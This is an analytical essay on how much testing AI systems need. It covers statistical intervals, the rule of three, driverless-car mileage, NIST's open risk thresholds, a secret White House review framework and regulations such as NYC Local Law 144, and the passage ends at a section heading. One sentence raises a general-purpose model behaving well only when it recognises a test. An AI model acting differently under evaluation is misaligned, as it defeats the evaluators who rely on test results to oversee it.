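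The NIST report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that might have been in a benchmark of that kind.

A chatbot that always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%, and running the test again gives no new information. Its generalized accuracy could still be anywhere from 71% to 87%, because another 100 questions might include more or fewer that it can answer. If a chatbot instead has an 80% chance of getting any question right on each attempt, ten runs amount to 1,000 independent attempts and narrow the interval to between 77% and 82%.

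Most models fall between these extremes. If a test has n questions and the model answers each of them k times, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

B/n + W/(nk)

Here B measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, and W measures how much its results vary on the same question. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so B/n drops out and enough repeated runs make the uncertainty negligible. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes B/n, which only more questions can reduce.

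The distinction matters most when a buyer compares products. According to *New Report*, an announcement on NIST's website, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor can then truthfully advertise that its model beat a rival on a benchmark, even though the buyer has no good evidence that it would do better on new, similar questions. Evaluators often report one figure without specifying which accuracy they mean. Intervals based on the usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of n, are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

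Small benchmarks need repeated runs. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) tested four open models on four benchmarks and estimated each model's chance of answering each question correctly. On the three benchmarks that demand more reasoning or careful instruction-following, these chances were spread across the range from 0 to 1, so the models could easily have got many of the questions either right or wrong. On the easier GSM8K maths problems, the chances were more often close to 0 or 1. Scores from only a few runs were unreliable, especially on small datasets. The models are old and mostly small, and current ones may answer more consistently.

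### What mixed models add

Keller and colleagues also recommend a method that is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the chance of a correct answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The evaluator treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a larger population, usually one with a bell-shaped distribution. If several AI models have answered the same questions, the evaluator can use all their answers to estimate how hard each question is, information that a simple average ignores.

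Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, it gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulties. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and a failed check may point to a flaw in the benchmark.

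The method also separates variation between questions (B) from variation between runs of the same question (W). The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, their results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, an evaluator should therefore lean towards writing more questions for the table task, while extra runs would help more on the logic task.

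Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so an "expert-level" label on a benchmark question is a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong. NIST suggests that people and models may struggle with different questions, or that the labels are wrong even for people.

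A mixed model is of little use to a hospital with one product and one set of images, but a purchasing body that tests 20 products on the same cases could gain a lot from one.

### The rule of three

Sometimes the failure of interest is so rare that the test finds none. The Wilson interval handles a mix of failures and successes, but there is a simpler calculation for a test with no failures.

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

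(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of that fraction is about −3.0, and for small p the bottom is almost exactly −p. So p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.)

If the X-ray system had flagged all 20 of the portable images, the rule would have given an upper limit of 15% on the miss rate. The exact figure is 14%, because the rule slightly overestimates the limit for small samples. A system with a perfect score on 20 images could therefore still miss one collapse in seven. Likewise, a chatbot that gives no dangerous answers in 200 attempts may still give one in every 67.

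To show with 95% confidence that failures occur in no more than 1 in 10,000 uses, a tester needs 29,956 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,400 trials, because the tester must add the chance of one failure to the chance of none. The table gives rounded figures for several rates and shows what each rate would mean for a service with a million uses a day.

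| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 1 |

A chatbot used about a million times a day could pass 30,000 trials without a dangerous answer and still produce 100 a day. To show that it would produce no more than one a year on average, the developer would need about 1.1 billion clean trials, equal to three years of use. For any service, showing that the expected number of failures in a given period is at most one takes three times as many clean trials as there are uses in that period.

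A good system can also fail these tests. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has a failure rate ten times lower than a limit of 1 in 10,000, yet it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 trials. The tester should decide beforehand what to do if that happens. Extending the test to 47,400 trials is reasonable if the plan allows for it, but a plan with two chances to pass needs slightly more trials than either figure to keep the same confidence.

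### Driverless cars

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. *Driving to Safety* examines how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

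That is the most favourable case. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing this with 80% power would take more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. More common events need less driving. Showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

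Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of driverless cars by test-driving alone before selling them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that it may be impossible to gauge their safety accurately until a great many are already on the road.

A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It had earlier reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in early July.

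Passing that mark does not show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The calculation requires miles without a death, and Waymo's comparison does not list deaths separately because the company considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The benchmark may also be wrong for these cars. The 1.09 figure covers all types of road and vehicle nationwide, whereas Waymo compares itself with drivers on surface streets in the same areas and advises against national averages because crash rates vary so much by place.

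The mileage is ample for less extreme outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The upper end of the 95% interval for that count of three is only about nine. A small count can be conclusive if the benchmark would have produced a much larger one. At the national death rate, however, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would be barely distinguishable from luck.

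An independent study reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This makes the company's figures hard to dismiss as marketing, but they average years of driving with many versions of the software. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and it uses other evidence to decide whether a new version is ready. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

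### Very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem much earlier, with stricter requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is still too few for a good estimate.

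Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined ways engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment with a small program, removing bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% by the sixth measurement. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and waiting for the last one to appear would take about 340,000 years. Developers who patch a chatbot after every bad answer face the same diminishing returns, because the common failures turn up first.

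Another hope was redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will coincide in about three runs in a trillion. But programmers find the same problems difficult, and when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Proving that coincident failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving that the whole system fails rarely enough. A developer that uses one language model to check another should be equally careful about multiplying their failure rates, particularly if the two had similar training.

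Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They showed that someone with no prior opinion of a program, after seeing it run for t hours without failing, should put the chance of a further s hours without failure at t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but a 95% chance of lasting only about another 53.

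An observer can be more confident only if they had good reasons for confidence before testing, such as a simple design or the developer's record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini found that these reasons are seldom strong enough. For example, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success on the next project at 11 in 12. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their analysis it does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

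Statistical testing can still be useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) showed that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore worries that standards will leave out such measurements because they aren't always practical, and that organisations that merely follow a standard will then miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics and software, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level but also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

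Testers can run many AI systems much faster than real life, which is an advantage over flight software. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait of 1.14 million years shrinks to 1.32 years. A hospital can run two years of X-rays through a detector over a weekend. But they also point out that somebody has to determine whether each output is correct. If an expert needs two minutes to judge a chatbot's answer, 30,000 answers take 1,000 hours. AI testers therefore usually run out of realistic cases with reliable answers long before they run out of computing time.

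Testing can provide most of the evidence for the X-ray system, which has a limit of one miss in 20. If a general-purpose model might help someone cause a catastrophe, the tolerable failure rate is so low that the developer will never show the model meets it by counting trials without a failure, so the developer needs another kind of evidence.

### How the calculations go wrong

All these formulas assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the vendor's 200 images came from only 100 patients, with two images each, and that the system always treated both images of a patient alike. The vendor would then have only 100 independent cases, and the interval would widen to between 88.8% and 97.8%, so the vendor could no longer rule out a rate below 90%. The effect can be much larger in tests for rare failures. If a developer produces 30,000 test prompts by rewording 300 situations 100 times each,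 a test with no failures may rule out only a failure rate above 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000.

The test cases must also resemble real use, and the tester has to notice failures. If a grader misses half the failures, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate doubles, from 3/n to 6/n for n tests.

The system must also stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a mailing-list post, quotes Strigini's view that the RAND calculation is right if neither the car nor the way people use it changes and accident-free mileage is the only evidence. An update breaks the first condition. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Strictly, the count of clean trials restarts at zero after every change. That is too severe for a new screen font but about right for a retrained model. For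 changes in between, the developer has to justify counting any earlier trials.

Vendors can most easily break the assumption that the reported score comes from a single test, often without meaning to. A system with a true detection rate of 93% has about a 17% chance of scoring 95% or better on 200 images. If the vendor tries ten equally good versions, each on its own 200 images, there is an 84% chance that at least one reaches 95%. The vendor would naturally sell that version and could honestly quote its score. But the usual interval for a 95% score, 91.0% to 97.3%, would be wrong because it doesn't account for picking the best of ten results.

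A developer can also get a clean record by repeating a test until the system passes. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 uses has a 5% chance of completing 29,956 trials without a failure. If the developer discards each failed batch, makes a change that doesn't help and starts again, it has a 40% chance of a clean batch within ten attempts.

A buyer who knows the number of attempts can correct for them. With ten attempts, a simple and cautious method is to calculate a 99.5% interval instead of a 95% one. For 190 out of 200, that interval runs from 88.7% to 97.9%. It is better to choose the version first and then test it once on cases that played no part in the choice.

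The hospital should treat its archive in this way. If it wants to lower the flag setting until the system catches enough collapsed lungs, it should do so on half of its 400 patients with collapsed lungs and keep the other half for a single final test, rather than adjust the setting on all 400 and report the final score. The final test would then have only 200 cases, so a score of 95% would again have an interval of 91.0% to 97.3%, this time for the hospital's own patients.

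## Why frameworks leave the threshold for sufficient testing open

A final test on 200 of its own patients would give the hospital a detection rate and an interval around it. To act on these results, the hospital also needs a limit on missed cases and a rule for how sure it must be of staying within that limit. The hospital had to choose its own limit of ten missed cases a year because NIST's framework doesn't set one.

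### What the AI RMF leaves open

NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation and calls the acceptable level of risk "highly contextual". It says organisations should first follow any existing limits in law, their sector or their profession. If they find none, they should define a "reasonable" tolerance, but NIST does not explain what "reasonable" means. It also does not say whose judgement should settle the threshold values for metrics.

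Other parts of the framework work only once somebody has supplied the missing numbers.

| Part of the AI RMF | What it calls for | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.3 | As much risk management as the organisation's tolerance requires | The tolerance |
| MAP 1.5 | A written record of the tolerance | The tolerance |
| MEASURE 2.6 | A demonstration that residual risk does not exceed the tolerance | The tolerance, and how sure is sure enough |
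| Section on prioritising risks | A halt to development and deployment when risk is unacceptable | The point at which risk becomes unacceptable |

The rule about halting is the closest NIST comes to setting a threshold. But one trigger for halting is severe harm that is already occurring, which is too late for the people harmed. Another is catastrophic risk, and somebody still has to judge how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as "present". A 2022 draft applied the rule to systems with the "highest" risk, and the American Civil Liberties Union objected in its comments (ACLU (2022)) that it was unclear how anybody would decide which systems those were. Version 1.0 replaced "highest" with "unacceptable", but it is still unclear how to decide which systems qualify.

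NIST's MEASURE 2.6 also does not specify how confident an organisation must be that residual risk is within its tolerance, so the organisation has to choose a level of confidence as well as a limit. On the vendor's figures, the hospital's best estimate is ten missed cases a year, exactly its limit, but the interval runs from five to 18. If the hospital goes by the best estimate, the residual risk does not exceed the tolerance. If it wants to be 95% sure, the vendor's evidence is not enough.

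NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not be "readily applicable" where organisations cannot yet specify their risk tolerance, but it does not say whether they should go ahead or wait until they can.

NIST's AI RMF and its 2025 outline for a testing standard together contain six arguments for leaving the threshold for sufficient testing largely open, though some appear only as warnings about measurement. Some of the six would justify having no threshold at all, while others only justify having different thresholds for different uses.

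### Uses differ

Acceptable risk depends on what a system does and where it is used. The AI RMF covers every kind of AI in every sector, so any single limit would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

Both premises are hard to deny. Suppose a small clinic gets 40 patients with a collapsed lung at night each year, and nobody reads their X-rays until morning. A detector that catches 80% of them would get 32 patients treated hours earlier, and the other eight would be no worse off. Now suppose a hospital that also gets 40 such patients wants to replace its night radiologist, who catches 38 of them, with the detector. The detector would miss six more cases than the radiologist, so the hospital should refuse a product that the clinic has good reason to accept.

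However, the argument only rules out a single limit for everything. Road authorities also deal with very different conditions, so they set many speed limits. NIST's framework already allows for such variety through profiles, which adapt it to a particular setting such as hiring or fair housing.

A defender of NIST could argue that even a profile for chest X-rays would be too coarse, because the clinic and the hospital need different limits for the same product and task. This is a good reason to let each buyer depart from a published limit but a weaker reason to publish none, because a buyer with no evaluation staff would gain a lot from a default figure and an explanation of when to change it.

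### Many risks have no agreed measure

A threshold is a value on some metric, and NIST says there is no consensus on robust and verifiable methods for measuring risk and trustworthiness across different uses. If a metric doesn't track the harm, any threshold on it is arbitrary, so NIST should not set one.

How well this argument works depends on the system. NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as relatively mature, with well-established testing methods. The X-ray system is an example, and the share of collapsed lungs it detects is a good metric. At the other extreme, NIST expects that testing and evaluation may never fully settle some heavily debated questions, including some about ethical behaviour.

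Part of the industry thinks NIST could standardise more. The trade association TechNet (2025), whose members include many leading AI developers, thanked NIST for not mandating particular testing methods. In the same letter, it asked for a standard library of mathematically defined metrics, because telling developers that a model should be "robust" or "fair" is not enough. Organisations would choose metrics from the library according to their context, risk tolerance and legal duties. This would make results easier to compare, but a developer could still pick the metric on which its product scores best.

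Setting a numerical threshold too early can also do harm. NIST warns that people may come to rely on a measurement in unexpected ways, and publishing a figure in a government document would make that more likely. The argument does support having no numerical threshold for now for a risk such as deception by a general-purpose model, because testers cannot yet tell whether the model behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test.

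NIST is right that being unable to measure a risk does not make the risk either high or low, but it gives no guidance on what to do until a measure exists. A decision-maker cannot stay neutral in the meantime, because the system either goes into use or it doesn't.

### Fixed metrics invite gaming

If a developer may sell its product only when it scores above a threshold, the developer has a reason to raise the score by any available means. Under Goodhart's law, the threshold then loses its meaning.

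Leaving the threshold open makes cheating easier, though. A vendor whose system scores 91% can claim afterwards that the threshold was always 90%. This is easier than gaming a fixed test, which requires some work on the product.

A reasonable argument for NIST's position is that a shared threshold does wider damage than one vendor's lenient standard, which affects only that vendor's customers. If every vendor tunes its product to the same benchmark, all the products may end up with the same blind spot. But the remedy for that is to keep the test cases secret, replace them often and use several metrics. The threshold can still be public, as a driving test can have a public pass mark and an unpredictable route.

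### Methods change quickly

International standards take years to agree on, but methods for testing AI can change within months, so a standard that prescribed methods in detail would be out of date by the time it was published. NIST rules out a specific or technical standard in its outline because the field is "developing too rapidly".

This is a good argument about methods, but a limit on harm doesn't have to change when the test does. The hospital could replace its archive test with a better one and still want no more than ten missed cases a year.

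The pass mark would have to change, however. If the new test contained only small collapses, a system that stays within the limit on the wards might score only 80%. The old pass mark of 95% would then reject a good product. An official pass mark would therefore need regular revision, which makes it poorly suited to an international standard, because those are slow to change.

When NIST released the AI RMF, it planned to update the online Playbook frequently and incorporate comments twice a year. It could publish pass marks there with an expiry date. The rapid pace of change is a reason to do so, but it hardly affects limits on harm.

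### Good qualities compete

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness. Improving one can make another worse. For example, privacy-protecting techniques can reduce accuracy when data are scarce. The characteristics have no common scale, so no formula can determine which combination is good enough.

The same difficulty arises even between two kinds of error. Suppose the hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, 200 of which show a collapsed lung, and can choose between two products.

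| Product | Detection rate | Missed cases a year | False-alarm rate | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 6 | 20% | 3,960 |
| B | 94% | 12 | 5% | 990 |

Choosing A over B prevents six missed cases but adds 2,970 false alarms, or 495 for each additional case caught. Testing can establish these numbers, but it can't determine whether the hospital should accept the extra false alarms. According to NIST, analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake.

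A regulator does not need a common scale if it sets a separate minimum for each quality. For example, a restaurant cannot make up for a blocked fire exit with a clean kitchen. NIST's remark that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" fits this approach.

Separate minimums can still conflict. If the hospital allows at most ten missed cases and at most 1,000 false alarms, both products fail, and it has to relax one of the limits or buy nothing. It must then weigh missed cases against false alarms after all, but as an explicit choice that others can question. NIST wants organisations to resolve trade-offs transparently and to be able to justify the result, and written minimums would help with both. The argument therefore rules out a single overall score for trustworthiness, but not separate minimums.

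### NIST has no mandate to decide for society

How much risk people should bear in return for the benefits of AI is a political question. NIST designed the AI RMF to be voluntary and "law- and regulation-agnostic", so that organisations can use it under any legal regime. Such a document has no authority to settle that question, so it should not set society's risk tolerance.

This is probably the best of the six arguments, and it doesn't depend on the state of the science. Even with perfect metrics, NIST would have no mandate to decide how many missed collapses a town should accept.

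But if NIST does not decide, the decision usually falls to the company or hospital that wants to use the system, which has no mandate from the public either. The ACLU adds that "society" is not a single party with a single tolerance for risk, and the people with power over a system are often not the people it puts at risk.

In NIST's defence, the AI RMF does constrain organisations. They are supposed to comply with laws and sector rules where these exist, and some of those rules set numerical limits. This defence is weakest for new uses of AI that no rule yet covers, where organisations have only the word "reasonable" to guide them. The argument therefore shows that someone other than NIST should set society's limits, but it does not show that society can do without them.

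### What NIST could require without choosing a number

All six arguments are about risk limits or pass marks, and they are much weaker against a minimum standard of evidence. NIST could ask every organisation to write down its limit, its metric and the confidence it needs before testing starts, and then to run enough cases to tell, with that confidence, whether the system meets the limit. The organisation would still choose the numbers, so NIST would need no political mandate. NIST would also not have to name any method that might soon be out of date. The organisation would have to state which risks nobody can measure, as MEASURE 1.1 already requires.

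The AI RMF calls for a documented tolerance and for testing that includes measures of uncertainty. But its functions have no fixed order, so an organisation can follow the framework and still write down its tolerance after seeing the results. For example, a vendor whose system scored 91% could then document a requirement of 90%.

A company could still choose a lax limit under the stricter rule, but it would have to do so before it knew its product's score. A buyer could ask to see the date the company chose the limit.

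### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science disagreed in the 1950s about whether the people who produce evidence should also judge when it is enough. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work.

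Suppose the losses from installing a bad X-ray system, in money and harm, would be nine times those from turning away a good one. The hospital should then install the system only if it is more than 90% sure that the system is good (9 / (9 + 1)). If the losses were equal, it would need to be only more than 50% sure. Evidence that makes the hospital 80% sure would therefore be sufficient in the second case but not in the first.

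Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is instead of accepting or rejecting it. The people who have to act can then combine that probability with how bad an error would be for them. Jeffrey also pointed out that there is often no single answer to how bad an error would be, because several decisions may depend on the same hypothesis. People need to be surer that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus if it will go to children than if it will go to animals. Similarly, an X-ray vendor sells to clinics and hospitals that would suffer differently from the same mistake.

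Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 80%, a scientist must accept that 80% is correct, which also requires enough evidence. Jeffrey did not think that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis meant accepting a second hypothesis about its probability.

Whoever is right about that, testers make choices with consequences before they have any probability to report. Heather Douglas made this argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She used studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many showed tumours. The X-ray vendor could face the same problem. Suppose that ten of its 200 collapsed lungs are borderline cases, of which the system flagged four. If the vendor leaves them out, the score rises from 95% to almost 98% (186 of 190). A careful tester can report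 the score both ways, which returns the decision to the buyer, but no tester can do this for every choice.

NIST divides the work mostly as Jeffrey does, with evaluators measuring and executive leadership taking responsibility for decisions about risk. In its outline, NIST wants evaluators to report how accurate and uncertain their results are, and readers to accept that many findings will be only probabilistic.

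Some of the tasks in the Measure function fit Rudner's account better. Under MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6, the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is valid, reliable and safe, and demonstrating safety requires deciding how much evidence is enough. If management has not told the testers how sure it needs to be, the testers will decide. They may use the 95% confidence level from their statistics textbook, even though it may be far too lenient for a drug and stricter than necessary for a belt buckle.

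### Developers as their own judges

Critics worry more about management judging its own product than about testers making management's decision. The ACLU considers it unrealistic to expect a profit-seeking company to use a voluntary framework to decide whether it should profit from a tool it has already invested in. It argues that without a regulator or a binding agreement with a third party, incentives will continue to favour profit and other people will bear the harm. An open threshold makes this worse because the company can set its own tolerance at a level its product already meets.

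Companies do sometimes restrain themselves. The ACLU itself mentions that Amazon scrapped a hiring program biased against women, and that Microsoft ended general access to some image-analysis tools that inferred people's emotions and gender. But Amazon's program was also inefficient, so the company gave up little by dropping it. A harmful but very profitable product would be a better test of voluntary restraint.

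An open threshold also shifts the burden of proof from the developer to outsiders. The developer does not have to show that its system meets a set threshold, but an outsider who finds a fault has to show that it is serious enough to matter. The developer can then reply that the fault is within the company's tolerance. The ACLU would place the burden on the developer. In its view, a system is not fit for production if nobody can feasibly account for its risks and costs.

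The main reply is that imperfect evaluations still help people decide. The vendor's result of 17 out of 20 comes from too small a sample to measure detection on portable images, but it is reason enough to keep the system off those images until the hospital has tested more. Imperfect tests can also show developers what to fix. Refusing every system with risks that nobody can fully measure would also harm people, such as the clinic's patients who wait until morning. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate all risk can waste scarce resources.

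The amount of proof required should depend on the decision's effects and how easy it would be to reverse. The ACLU's rule seems too strict for a trial in which doctors still read every image, but about right for one of the ACLU's own examples, software that a government uses to detect fraudulent benefit claims. People who lose their income because of an error may not be able to wait for a correction. The ACLU notes that the agency might spend millions each on building the system, auditing it, and compensating people it had wrongly refused.

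The ACLU also proposes that organisations publish in advance the conditions under which they would abandon a system, along with a plan for doing so. This would not require an official numerical threshold. Organisations could still choose weak conditions, but they could not quietly change them after a bad result.

TechNet also wants more to be fixed in advance. It asked NIST for a standard scale of severity and likelihood, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security experts use to rate software flaws. Such a scale would make it harder for a developer to describe a critical fault as minor. TechNet and the ACLU disagree much more about who should decide. TechNet would let each organisation set its own risk tolerance, while the ACLU wants the communities that a system affects to be among the decision-makers.

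### The unpublished White House framework

NIST's published framework sets no number, while the White House has adopted a threshold for the most capable AI models that the public cannot see. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for reviewing such models before release. *Axios' White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors (2026)* reports that the tests of hacking ability and the threshold that determines which models the order covers are both classified under the order. Officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release.

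An official told Axios that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, was less sure that the text was final, because on 4 August companies were still reviewing what sources called the current draft.

The order neither classifies the framework nor requires its publication, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only participating companies were to receive the details. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies at the August meeting. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations, although Forlini's sources say some smaller companies attended.

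The hidden threshold determines which models the government reviews, not how well a model must do in the review. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the public will see neither the evaluation criteria nor the reasoning behind the outcomes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework contains any standard for sufficient testing.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, was quoted by Forlini calling the decision "baffling" and objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In a letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators asked what public process and standards the administration uses to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict. They argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving incentives to build and use trusted American models.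 Rocco reports in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework* that 28 organisations asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework.

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them, and a hostile government could learn from them which hacking skills worry American officials most. The threshold might also be worth hiding, since a developer that knew it could try to keep a model's score just below it. These reasons do not justify hiding who makes the decision, what kinds of evidence count, or how a developer can challenge the result.

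An outside check is also possible without publication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, assess the process, while the agencies keep the final decision. This would take more time, but it would address the risk of error without revealing the tests. It would do less for smaller developers that want to know the rules.

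The word "voluntary" may also understate the government's influence. Forlini reports that in June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. This precedent gives developers a strong reason to cooperate. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats companies alike.

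Attempts to obtain the text have had little success. After the non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the government released 132 pages of records, but Marcus judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

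The results of government tests may also become harder to find. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on models while the administration carries out the order. A hospital told that the government reviewed the model behind its chatbot therefore cannot find out what the testers looked for, what they found or whether they asked for changes, which makes the review of very little use for the hospital's own decision.

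## Setting a threshold for a particular decision

Regulators in New York, Brussels and Beijing have gone further than NIST and written test thresholds, or a duty to set them, into their rules. The table lists five of these rules, roughly from least to most prescriptive.

| Rule | What it fixes | Who chooses the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, for hiring software in New York City | The metric | Nobody |
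| The EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | That a metric and a threshold must exist before testing | The provider |
| The EU's code of practice, for general-purpose models | That criteria for acceptable risk must exist | The developer |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for driverless vehicles | An indicative death rate, and firm requirements for some traffic situations | Mostly the manufacturer |
| GB/T 45654-2025, for generative AI services in China | Numbers of test questions and pass rates | The standard's drafters |

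### A metric without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices, according to the final rules notice from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023). Auditors must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, according to the entry *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

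An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.60. The employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although laws against discrimination still apply.

A shared metric makes audits easier to compare, but few have been published. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where DCWP had found one. Because the law sets no pass mark, it relies on embarrassment to change employers'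 behaviour, which employers can avoid by not publishing an audit.

### A duty to choose a threshold first

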